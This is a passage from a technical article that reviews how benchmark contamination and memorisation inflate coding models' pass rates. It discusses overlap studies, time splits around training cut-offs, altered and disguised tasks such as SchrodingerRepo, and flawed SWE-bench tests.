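The check does not work on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with solutions in the Pile also had solutions in StarCoderData, so neither model can serve as an unexposed comparison. Both models did far better on these problems, which could be because they had seen solutions, because the problems were easier, or both. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between exposure and success does not depend on difficulty. Their evidence supports this for StarCoderBase on MBPP, but not for HumanEval.

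The estimates also depend on how close a match must be to count. When the researchers removed every HumanEval problem with a similarity score above 90, StarCoderBase's pass rate fell to 15.2%, about 15 points below its score on the full benchmark. When they lowered the threshold to 80, the rate rose to 20.0%, but only about 60 problems were left.

Repeated exposure to a solution did not always help the model. One MBPP problem asks for "the closest smaller number than n", and the reference solution returns n − 1. Similar code appeared at least ten times in StarCoderData, but StarCoderBase wrote a function that usually rounds down to a multiple of ten. Riddell and colleagues suggest that such a simple program may be hard for a model to associate with any particular description.

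*BenchChecker* (2026) applies a similar subtraction to bug fixes in real repositories. Removing the tasks that its tool flagged as contaminated lowered the pass rates of the top ten submissions by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in several programming languages. These are relative falls, so a submission that scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified would lose at most about 8 points.

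The effect was larger on harder tasks. On SWE-bench Verified fixes rated at one to four hours, every submission lost more than 20% of its pass rate, compared with less than 10% on quicker fixes. One would expect this if recall helps most where a model would otherwise fail. But the benchmark has only about 45 fixes rated at over an hour, so a few tasks can change the result a lot, and the flagged tasks may not be as hard as others in the same group.

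*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the heaviest exposure on record. The researchers tested four base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and a benchmark problem, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next HumanEval problems in order, including the reference solutions and a typo from the original. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96.3% of the benchmark, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

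The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced problem as wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66%. They attribute the difference to leaked problems, which is correct only if ERNIE would have failed every reproduced problem without prior exposure. HumanEval is easy for current models, and if ERNIE would have passed 90% of the reproduced problems anyway, exposure raised its score by about 10 points.

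The adjusted score also depends heavily on exact wording. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval with more tests, but ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of them in the form HumanEval+ uses. The adjustment therefore lowers the model's score by 96 points on HumanEval and by at most 6 on HumanEval+, although the two require nearly the same skill.

### Problems from before and after a training cut-off

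A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem written after its training cut-off, the date on which its training data ends. A sudden fall in the pass rate on problems written after that date may therefore be a sign that the model was recalling solutions to earlier ones.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues tested GPT-4 in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*. The model's training data ended in September 2021, apart from some small later additions. They used programming problems from Codeforces and mathematical puzzles from Project Euler, two sites that had published new problems for more than a decade. They counted each problem's mentions on GitHub, then estimated how well that count predicted GPT-4's success after controlling for the problem's difficulty rating.

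Among problems released before the cut-off, GPT-4 did better on those with more mentions. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test on Codeforces and 47.8% higher odds of a correct answer on Project Euler. Those increases would raise a 20% chance of success to about 21% and 27%, respectively. After the cut-off, there was no significant association on Codeforces. The association could not be estimated on Project Euler, because none of the models solved any of the 73 later problems.

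The Project Euler result is good evidence of recall. Each puzzle has a single answer, usually a number, which people normally find by writing a program. The models had to answer without writing any code, which would be easy for a model that had seen the answer but often close to impossible for one that had to work it out. Because the models wrote no code, we can learn little from this result about how much exposure helps a model that is writing and testing a program.

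The Codeforces result is less clear. Roberts and colleagues found no significant change in the problems' difficulty or topics after the cut-off, which makes it less likely that the later ones were simply harder. However, newer problems had less time to spread across GitHub, so any link with popularity would have been harder to detect. The researchers also expected the models to reproduce the titles of problems with more mentions more easily, but found no such pattern. They measured the share of tests passed, so their figures do not translate directly into pass@1.

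*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with a benchmark that keeps adding new problems. The paper's version has 612 problems that the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces published between May 2023 and August 2024. A DeepSeek base model released in 2023 passed about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from that September. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, passed 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

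Both falls suggest that prior exposure inflates pass rates, but neither measures the effect well. There were only about 20 LeetCode problems a month, and a model with a true pass rate of 10% would fail all 20 about one time in eight. The difference between 60% and zero therefore probably exaggerates the effect. Codestral's fall of 8 points is based on more problems, though later contests may have been harder.

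Two further results make recall a more likely explanation for the fall in the DeepSeek model's results. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's results did not vary significantly over the same months, which suggests that the LeetCode problems had not suddenly become much harder. The DeepSeek model's results on AtCoder problems were also fairly steady, so it was not worse at recent problems in general. It may have trained on LeetCode solutions but few AtCoder ones.

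Without comparisons of this kind, a fall in pass rates after the cut-off is weak evidence of memorisation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, asked five leading models to forecast events that were settled at least 30 days after the models' training cut-offs. The models could not have memorised any of the outcomes, but four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model's training data includes information about the period just before its cut-off, and this information gradually goes out of date.

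Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and dates alone cannot separate this effect from memorisation, however many questions there are. They propose looking for a jump exactly at the cut-off, because general knowledge should fade gradually whereas memorised answers should stop abruptly. They also propose comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen any of the answers, and subtracting any change that the second model also shows.

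Their questions were about world events, but code has the same problem. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on successive versions of popular programming libraries. Where a library's features were changing, scores fell by 4.8 points from older to newer versions released before the model's cut-off, and by a further 8.3 points for versions released after it. The researchers attribute the decline to there being less code that used the newer versions when the model was trained. A programmer who had used a library for years would also do better with the older version, and few people would call their higher score inflated.

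Difficulty can mislead in the same way. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) had models write test cases for LeetCode programs. OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on programs from after its October 2023 cut-off. Three models with later cut-offs, which could have seen all the programs, did worse on the same ones by a similar proportion. The later programs were more complicated, averaging 289 statements to follow instead of 220, which could explain a drop that looks like a sign of memorisation.

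Time splits on newer models have given mixed results. *InteractBench* (2026) looked for a sharp fall in the scores of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found none. But its method could easily miss one. For each year, it averaged scores on all problems from that year onwards, so even an abrupt fall at the cut-off would appear as a gradual decline in the years before it.

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) compared crash-causing Linux kernel bugs fixed before and after January 2025. Gemini 3 Pro's patches were more often nearly identical to the developers' own for the earlier bugs. This may reflect recall, although some of the later bugs were in parts of the kernel that the earlier set did not cover. The finding also concerns similarity to the developers' patches, not pass rates.

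### Deliberate exposure and disguised copies

Experimenters can avoid many of these difficulties by controlling what the model has seen. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of exposure, in which a model had seen only the question (such as a description of a function), only the answer, both in separate places, or both as a pair.

The researchers could train only small models from scratch. For two larger models, LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder with 15.5 billion, they used the published training data to identify code the models had seen. To test paired exposure, where a description and its code appear together, they chose 100 functions per task, each with a description directly above the code. They made a second version of each function by changing names, for example from `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`, while keeping the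 logic the same and the length about the same. The models had seen the originals but not the renamed versions, so any difference in scores should be due to exposure.

Only seeing the question and answer together made a significant difference. When the models wrote code from a description, their scores were 5.62% to 21.82% higher on the originals. Seeing only the question, only the answer, or both separately had no significant benefit, though for the large models the researchers could test separate exposure only on translation between programming languages.

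The percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. The 21.82% figure is the relative increase in StarCoder's Python score, which rose from 4.72 to 5.75 out of 100. The largest absolute gain in code generation was about 2.6 points.

Yang, Lin and colleagues measured how similar the generated code was to the reference, but did not run any tests on the generated code. They used two similarity scores. CrystalBLEU counts shared sequences of tokens but ignores the most common ones, and CodeBLEU also compares the structure of the programs and how data moves through them. Neither score measures whether the code works, so the results are not estimates of how much prior exposure inflates pass rates.

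A similarity score can easily fail to reflect whether code passes its tests. Suppose a model is given the renamed version of a function but recalls the original and writes `fieldName` throughout. Its code may work perfectly, but it will score lower because the reference now uses `fieldIdentifier`. The experiment would then show an advantage for the original even though both answers pass. Conversely, one wrong token can make a program fail without much effect on its similarity score.

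The finding about pairs still helps explain why seeing a solution may not be enough. StarCoderBase's training data contained many examples of code that returns n − 1, but perhaps few next to a request for the closest smaller number. Similarly, a model trained on the pull request for Django's username validator, which shows the bug and the repair together, is more likely to benefit during a test than one trained only on the repaired code. Function names may help in a similar way. Riddell and colleagues point out that benchmark prompts often include the function's name, which can be enough for a model to reproduce the code that followed it in training.

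Yang, Lin and colleagues put test questions and their answers into the training data of a 150-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Before any further training, the model scored significantly higher than a version that had not seen the questions and answers. After they fine-tuned it on up to 100,000 examples of the task, the difference was no longer significant. With only 500 examples, the advantage usually lasted for the first few passes through the examples and then faded.

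They conclude that fine-tuned models of this kind are safe to use despite earlier contamination. Extending this to current coding models would be risky, because they are far larger and can retain much more. In its audit, OpenAI got assistants such as GPT-5.2-Chat to reproduce benchmark material long after their initial training. Later training may also include the benchmark tasks, which would add to the exposure.

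### Copied code in whole projects

*E2E-SWE*, from researchers at Meta, allows a comparison using current models and real tests. Its 186 tasks are based on public GitHub projects in 11 programming languages, with a median of 7,360 lines of code. The agent gets a written specification and an empty folder, and must build the whole project without internet access. Engineers wrote new specifications and tests with the help of a language model, so the agent can organise the code in any way. It completes a task only if its code passes every test. Pass rates for the 13 models ranged from 11.7% to 67.7%.

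To look for memorisation, the researchers measured 12-gram containment. A 12-gram is a run of 12 consecutive tokens, and the runs overlap, with a new one starting at every token:

containment = 12-grams in the model's code that also occur in the original project / all 12-grams in the model's code

The five-line function from the previous section, which adds up the even numbers in a list, has 20 tokens and therefore nine 12-grams, starting at tokens 1 to 9. If a model copies it but writes `total = 0.0` instead of `total = 0`, only the third token changes. Three of the 12-grams include that token, so the other six still match and containment is 67%. If the model instead renames the variable `n` to `x`, containment is zero, because every 12-gram includes the tenth token, which is `n`.

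High containment in a large project therefore means that the model reproduced long stretches almost word for word, not that it reproduced the whole project. A model that copied half the original files and wrote nothing else would score 100% containment and probably fail the tests. The agents usually wrote much less code than the original projects contained.

Three Claude models had the most tasks with high containment. The table compares their pass rates on tasks above 50% containment and on the rest. The standard errors are estimates from the overall pass rates and the number of tasks in each group.

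| Model | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Overall pass rate | Difference in pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | 13 | 65.3% | −0.6 points | about 9 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 10 | 67.7% | +9.6 points | about 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 | 8 | 51.9% | +5.3 points | about 11 points |

The task itself does not seem to require such a close match. Eight of the other models had no task with containment above 50%, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 61.2% of the tasks although its highest containment was only 14.35%. This kind of baseline, which is missing for SWE-bench, makes memorisation by far the most likely explanation for the Claude models' highest containment scores, several of which were above 97%.

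Whether memorisation helped them pass is another matter. *E2E-SWE* concludes that heavy overlap is far from guaranteeing success, which is correct, but the groups are too small to show that it makes no difference. The standard error of a difference between two pass rates is roughly:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the overall pass rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks in the two groups. For Opus 5, the standard error is √[0.677 × 0.323 × (1/25 + 1/161)], or about 0.10. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly −10 to +29 points. The results are compatible with no effect or a large one.

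The average difference across the three models is about 5 points. If their results were independent, the standard error would be about 6 points, but all three attempted the same tasks and may have memorised many of the same projects, so the uncertainty is probably greater. Halving the standard error for Opus 5 would require about four times as many tasks, or about 750.

A larger benchmark would still not show that copying caused the difference, because nobody randomly chose which projects the models would memorise. Small projects may be easier both to memorise and to build, which would make copying look more helpful than it is. Famous projects may be more complicated than obscure ones, which would make it look less helpful.

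The groups also depend on what the model did during the test. An agent might start with remembered code and rewrite much of it to meet the specification. If it passed, its success would count towards the low-containment group, even though recall had helped. Another agent might use remembered code only when it was stuck, in which case high containment would be a sign of difficulty.

The researchers could improve their analysis by checking, as Riddell and colleagues did on MBPP, how another model performed on the same tasks. Here, that would mean looking at GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the 25 tasks where Opus 5 had high containment. If Sol did 10 points worse on them than on the others while Opus 5 did 10 points better, copying would seem to help Opus 5 much more than the raw difference suggests. If both did 10 points better, the tasks would probably just be easier.

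### What these results imply for the inflation formula

Inflation is e(r − g), where e is the share of tasks the model recalls, r is its pass rate on those tasks, and g is the pass rate it would have had on them without exposure. The overlap studies approximate e and r but don't measure g. Their values for e and r are approximate because they count solutions that the model saw or reproduced in part, whether or not it recalled them in full.

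Even a very high value of e leaves the inflation in pass rates largely uncertain. ERNIE's value of 96.3% on HumanEval is compatible with inflation of anywhere from about zero to 96 percentage points.

We also can't assume that r is close to 100%. StarCoderBase passed 71.2% of the MBPP problems whose solutions it had seen, and the Claude models failed many of the projects they had partly copied. Recalling a five-line function may be enough to pass, but a model that recalls most of a 7,000-line project can still fail because of one missing feature.

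If we use the unseen tasks in place of g, as Singh and colleagues do, the estimated gain on *E2E-SWE* is about 1.3 points for Opus 5, 0.7 for Opus 4.8 and slightly below zero for Fable 5. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals are only 3 to 4 points. These gains are lower than the 8 points for StarCoderBase partly because high-containment tasks make up a smaller share of the benchmark. The estimates would be too low if the high-containment tasks were unusually hard, or if the models also drew on memorised code in tasks with containment below 50%.

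Time splits compare pass rates on older and newer tasks, so the gap reflects any change in difficulty and any decline in how useful the model's knowledge is for newer tasks, as well as recall. The gap can serve as an estimate of how much recall inflates pass rates only after a comparison with another model has removed those other effects.

No single percentage can therefore convert a published score into the score a model would have achieved without exposure. On easy tasks, current models have little to gain from recall, however much of the benchmark they have memorised. The potential gain is larger on difficult bugs, and the *BenchChecker* results suggest that models achieve some of it. An evaluator who wants a figure for a particular model should estimate g from a similar model that has not seen those tasks, and report a range wide enough to allow for the differences between the two models.

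## What happens when a familiar task is changed?

Evaluators who cannot retrain a model, or find a similar one that never saw the tasks, can change a task in one of two ways and see whether the model still solves it. With Django's username bug, an evaluator could add a requirement to the issue, such as banning plus signs from usernames. The official pattern, `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, would then be wrong, and a model that reproduced it would fail. Or the evaluator could leave the bug alone but rename the two validators, move them to another file and reword the report. The official change would still be right, but the model might not recognise the task.

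A model that recalls the old answer gets the task wrong if the change calls for a different one. If only the names or wording change, the old answer still passes, so a fall in the pass rate suggests that the familiar names or wording had been helping the model. Disguising a task in this way also takes less work than altering its meaning. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024) includes variants of both types, made from HumanEval. It disguises all 164 problems, because the original solutions still applied, but has only 100 problems for each way of altering the meaning, since these needed more checking.

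### When the old answer is wrong

*Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar and D'Ambros, 2022) is an early test of Codex on 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a site where programmers practise and compete. Codex solved 111 from the description alone, and all 115 once the researchers added a few worked examples. They then altered 20 problems that were easy to vary. For example, they changed a problem about finding the sum of the numbers in a set to require the product instead, but Codex still wrote the program for the sum. It failed 17 of the 20 altered problems, often by returning the original solution.

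A model that can add up a set of numbers should be able to multiply them, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain this failure. Karmakar and D'Ambros also found separate evidence that Codex had memorised HackerRank solutions. They removed the instructions about input and output format from 100 problems, and Codex still produced the right format for 84. For 88 problems whose opening sentence did not state the goal, they gave Codex only that sentence, and it wrote a full working solution to 33. One such sentence said that a Dr John Wesley had a spreadsheet containing students' marks and a few other details. Codex wrote a program to calculate the average mark, as the missing text required. It might have guessed that the task was to find the average, but the program also had to read the data in the site's particular format.

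Twenty hand-picked problems are a small sample, and the paper does not count how many of the 17 failures were copies of the old solution. Even so, memorisation is the best explanation for failures like the sum and the product, because the same model could reproduce many of the site's solutions when most of the question was missing.

### The Harmful Memorization Index

Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in each reference solution, then write a description that matched the new code but stayed close to the original wording. One original task is to write a function that converts a number to binary, so that 8 becomes `1000`. The altered task is to return the binary digits in reverse order, so that 8 becomes `0001`. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, solved the original and failed the altered version.

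Their Harmful Memorization Index combines two measurements:

index = similarity to the old solutions × relative drop in accuracy

relative drop = 1 − (pass rate on altered tasks / pass rate on original tasks), or 0 if the pass rate did not fall

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of two scores. One compares the programs' structure, and the other counts the token edits needed to turn one program into the other. Multiplying similarity by the drop avoids penalising a model that reuses old code where it still works.

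BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 Python tasks, harder than those in MBPP. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B passed 41.75% of the original tasks and about 26.4% of the altered ones, a relative drop of 0.3676. The average similarity between its answers to the altered tasks and the original solutions was 0.2404. The model's index was therefore 0.2404 × 0.3676, or 0.088.

It is hard to say whether 0.088 is high. The index also has a flaw, because it averages similarity over all the altered tasks, including those the model got right. Suppose a model passes ten original tasks and five of the altered versions. If its five wrong answers have a similarity of 0.8 to the old solutions and its five right answers have none, the index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the similarities are swapped, the index is still 0.2, even though none of the wrong answers resembles the old code. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a version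 that multiplies similarity by failure task by task, counting only tasks whose originals the model solved. That version would be 0.4 in the first case and zero in the second.

The way GPT-5 writes descriptions might have caused the drop in accuracy, so the researchers had GPT-5 reword the original tasks without changing the answers. They tested Qwen-2.5 models of several sizes on BigCodeBench and MBPP+, a set of 378 MBPP tasks with more thorough tests. The table shows the average relative drop.

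| Benchmark | Reworded, same answer | Altered, new answer |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0.000 | 0.118 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.054 | 0.459 |

The models clearly had more trouble with the new requirements than with the new wording. The altered tasks don't seem to have been harder overall. Four experienced programmers judged the original and altered versions about equally difficult in 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs, the altered version harder in 11%, and the altered version easier in 10%.

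However, the reworded tasks kept their original tests, while the altered BigCodeBench tasks needed new ones. If the new tests were stricter, pass rates would have fallen even for a model with no memory of the original tasks. This problem is less likely for MBPP+, where the researchers kept the old test inputs and only recalculated the correct outputs. Pass rates fell much less on MBPP+. Its simpler tasks probably explain much of that difference, but the new BigCodeBench tests may explain some of it.

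Large models did well on altered versions of easy tasks. On MBPP+, the index was zero for both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, and the Qwen model passed slightly more of the altered tasks than of the originals (77.2% compared with 75.1%). The smallest Qwen model (0.5B parameters) scored 0.072. Swapping one operation for another, which Codex had handled badly, made little difference to Qwen-2.5-14B. It passed 37 of the 52 tasks altered this way and 39 of the originals. The larger models' answers often looked more like the old solutions than the smaller models' did, so the larger models were adapting familiar code correctly. On the harder BigCodeBench, though, Qwen-2.5-32B still had an index of 0.114.

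Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on problems paired with their reference solutions, raised the index sharply, from 0.072 to 0.182 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers measured this on tasks left out of the fine-tuning, so memorising those tasks' solutions during fine-tuning does not explain the rise. They suggest that the model had come to rely more on learned patterns, or had become worse at adapting.

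Fine-tuning changed the number of tasks solved only slightly. The published rates imply that, out of 228 tasks, the fine-tuned model solved 63 originals instead of 59, and 35 altered versions instead of 37. The similarity of its code to the old solutions more than doubled, from 0.19 to 0.41. Most of the rise in the index therefore came from this greater similarity, which is to be expected after training a model to imitate reference solutions. Reinforcement learning, in which the model was rewarded when its code passed the tests, left the index at 0.080. That model solved 39 altered tasks, only four more than the fine-tuned one.

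### Familiar projects under new names

SWE-bench tasks are harder to alter in this way because a new requirement may affect code in many files. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* instead keeps each bug and disguises the project around it.

The researchers' earlier recall test, in which human experts revealed each issue piece by piece, showed that models could reproduce details of most SWE-bench Verified tasks before seeing any code. It did not show whether this recall helped them in an ordinary run.

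To find out, the researchers built SchrodingerRepo, a tool that makes four changes to a task. It rewords the issue. It renames the project's own files, classes and functions, but not Python's built-in names or outside libraries. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`, with "Ledger" replacing "Query" in other names too. The tool shows the agent only the new names and translates the agent's commands back to the original ones. It also shuffles the order of functions and classes in the files that the reference patch changes, and rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, including the bug. For the shuffled and rewritten code, the researchers ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug remained and everything else still worked.

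The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified and the average number of actions, such as searching or opening a file, that an agent took per task. The disguised results are averages over three disguises.

| Model | Original | Renamed only | All four changes | Fall | Actions, original | Actions, all four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 points | 20 | 33 |
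| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 points | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 14.4 points | 51 | 92 |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the issue did not change the scores of the two OpenAI models but lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points, while shuffling or rewriting the code lowered scores by between 0.8 and 3.4 points. These results fit those of Zhang and colleagues, whose models also performed well with new wording.

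The researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall, and its score fell more than any other model's. We would expect this if recall had been raising its score, but Gemini may differ from the other models in other ways. A more informative test would compare how far a single model's score falls on tasks it could recall with how far it falls on tasks it could not.

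The two models that the researchers analysed spent more than 80% of their extra actions finding and reading code rather than editing or testing it. In Django task 11999, for example, the agent had to fix a bug in `get_FOO_display()`, a method that Django creates automatically, where FOO stands for the name of a field. Django's version overwrote any version the programmer had written. With the original names, the agent searched Django's database code for the method, quickly found the right file and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised project, it listed directories, searched the source and test files, and built a small example to check its understanding. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

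The agent needed much less work when the names were familiar, but it still solved the disguised version. It came close to failing because the researchers allowed at most 250 actions per task. Some of the fall in pass rates may therefore come from agents that would have fixed the bug if allowed more actions. This matters most for DeepSeek's agent, which averaged 100 actions on the disguised tasks.

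The researchers' main evidence that the disguise does not simply make bugs harder to fix comes from 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini was released, so the model could not have trained on their solutions. It passed 17.27% of them both with the original names and with the disguise.

The identical pass rates on the newer tasks come from only 19 solved tasks and one model. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its passes when the tasks were disguised. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be four or five passes, which chance variation between runs could easily hide. The disguise could therefore still make every task harder.

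The number of actions is better evidence because it does not depend on so few successes. It rose by 8% on the newer tasks, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If new names slowed the agent equally everywhere, the two increases should have been closer. But among the newer tasks, the increase was larger in old and widely used projects. The model could not have memorised those fixes, so the new names seem to have stopped it from using its general knowledge of the projects.

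### Small changes across many benchmarks

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks after making small changes to the tasks. If a task began with an English description, they paraphrased it in five versions, each further from the original. If it began with code, they replaced more and more of the variable names with random ones. They expected a model that had memorised the original to do well at first and then drop sharply, and a model that understood the task to decline gradually. Their sensitivity score is the largest drop in performance between one version and the next.

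Most models scored below 0.4 on most benchmarks that involve writing code from a description, but StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. The researchers suggest that StarCoder may have memorised some of them, which is plausible because they report that its training data included APPS. But that data also included CodeContests, another benchmark in the study, and they report no similar peak there, so the method seems to have detected one known exposure and missed another.

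Low sensitivity scores are just as hard to interpret. Researchers have long suspected that models saw the answers to Defects4J, a set of 854 bugs from real Java projects, during training. Yet sensitivity on Defects4J was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other bug-fixing benchmarks. On CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes, it was below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues take these low scores as a sign that the models had learned general skills, and say this challenges the concerns about leaked answers.

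They also give a good reason to doubt this conclusion. If a model sees many copies of the same code in training, it may learn to recognise the code despite small changes. A famous bug could then have a low score because the model had memorised it thoroughly. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every version would also score low. The researchers also accept that high scores may reflect gaps in a model's knowledge instead of memorisation. Sensitivity is therefore useful for finding models and benchmarks that deserve a closer look, but it cannot establish whether a model has memorised a benchmark.

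### Do unfamiliar names hinder everyone?

If new names make code harder for any reader, a fall in the pass rate is weak evidence of memorisation. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) compare models with people in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* They used results from an earlier study in which 50 computer science students read short functions and predicted their output, and gave the same functions to seven small models. The table includes the two models that did best.

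| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Meaningless names made little difference to the accuracy of the models or the students, although the students took noticeably longer to answer. Misleading names lowered the two models' accuracy by more than 10 points and the students' by only 2 or 3. The most experienced students did better with misleading names (55.6% compared with 40.5%), but dividing 50 people by experience leaves small groups. On this evidence, models depend on sensible names more than people do. This doesn't show that they had memorised the functions, because a model could learn from millions of programs that a function called `compute_max` probably returns a maximum.

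SchrodingerRepo's replacement names are ordinary words with meanings of their own, which affects how we should read its results. "Ledger" suggests accounts, so a reader might expect `LedgerSuite` to involve money. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that misleading names hurt models' performance more than random strings do, though that research used older and much smaller models. SchrodingerRepo may therefore be misleading the agents as well as removing names they recognise.

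The student experiment also didn't test searching, since each function had fewer than 15 lines. In a codebase of several hundred thousand lines, people and agents rely on names to find the relevant code. In the Django case, the agent looked for methods to do with "display", but the wording in the disguised code was about rendering a label. This suggests that the wording of the issue no longer quite matched the code, in which case a simple text search would have failed for a human newcomer too.

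Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, separated the effect of names from the effect of recall. They asked models to predict the output of 96 fairly complex LiveCodeBench programs, first with the original names and then with new ones. Some new names were misleading, and others were strings of similar-looking characters. In a second test, they gave the programs new inputs that should produce different outputs, and counted how often a model returned the output for the old input. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, because a model could easily return the old output by chance.

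With the original names, GPT-4o returned an old output 13 times, which is good evidence of recall. With misleading names it did so only twice, so the original names had apparently been triggering the recall. Yet its accuracy on the original inputs hardly changed, falling from 82.9% to 82.3%. With look-alike names, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 68.7%, although it still returned five old outputs. DeepSeek V3 never returned an old output for these programs, but look-alike names still cut its accuracy from 99.3% to 91.8%.

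The falls in accuracy therefore did not correspond to the amount of recall. *When Names Disappear* concludes that existing benchmarks reward memorisation of naming patterns, but its figures suggest that much of the fall with look-alike names happened because the names were hard to read. The test with new inputs is much better evidence of memorisation, since a model that followed the program would have little reason to give the old output for a new input.

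SchrodingerRepo also lowered scores on a task with no bug to fix. When the researchers asked the models questions about the code of three other projects, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 73.0 to 72.4. GPT-5.4-mini could not have lost these points by failing to recall a patch. *RepoMirage* (2026) makes similar changes to bug-fixing tasks, but to test how well agents reason about a codebase's structure. On that interpretation, a lower pass rate is a sign of weak reasoning, whether or not the model had seen the original fix.

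### Failing to adapt without having memorised

Altered tasks avoid the problem of confusing names, but a model can fail them for reasons other than memorisation. Karmakar and D'Ambros also altered some HumanEval problems, which were probably not in Codex's training data. One of the original problems asks for a function that applies XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Codex solved it but failed when asked for NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. If Codex had never seen the original solution, recalling it can't explain the failure. Codex may have seen many more programs that use XOR. In another altered problem, Codex sometimes treated "twenty-three" as a subtraction, which looks more like a misreading of the prompt than memorisation.

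People make similar mistakes. An exam candidate who has practised one type of question may answer the question they expected instead of the one on the page, even if they have never seen that exact paper. Zhang and colleagues use "harmful memorization" to describe how a model behaves, and accept that a high score on their index does not show that the original task was in the model's training data. The name is therefore rather misleading, since a model can score highly without having memorised anything specific.

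An evaluator who attributes a failure to memorisation needs separate evidence that the model has memorised the original answer. Codex's solutions to problems with missing instructions are such evidence. SchrodingerRepo could also provide it by altering the SWE-bench tasks whose patches the models recalled and checking whether the models submitted the old patches.

A model can pass an altered task and still have the original memorised. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the username patch from memory, but it might still easily remove the plus sign if the issue required that. Such a pass would show that the memorised patch did not stop the model from making the change, and that the model could do at least some of the work without recalling it.

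Disguised tasks could in principle measure inflation directly. If a disguise prevented all recall and had no other effect, the disguised pass rate would equal the model's pass rate without exposure, and GPT-5.1's score on SWE-bench Verified would be inflated by 8.4 points. This estimate is too high if the new names confuse the agent or keep it from using its ordinary knowledge of Django, and too low if the agent still recognises Django from the structure of the code or the outside libraries it uses. The results so far do not show which error is larger, so the 6 to 14 points that the models lost are best read as the effect of working in an unfamiliar project. The loss of recalled fixes may account for only a small part of that effect.

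## When the tests themselves reward recall

Some of SWE-bench's tests reject working code and others accept faulty code, because the tests come from the pull request that fixed the bug. The developers wrote them to confirm that their own fix worked, not to judge fixes that other people might write. When a test rejects other working fixes, a model that remembers the original one has an advantage. The argument that recall does no harm assumes that the tests accept all correct code and nothing else, which is not always true of SWE-bench.

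### Tests that reject working code

For its 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of the code that the issue did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the issue did not ask for. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

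The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks in this audit, which did not cover the other 362 in SWE-bench Verified. Unfair tests make models fail, so they are bound to be more common among tasks that a good model keeps failing. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. Brand and Denain of Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark's tasks were flawed, which now looks too low.

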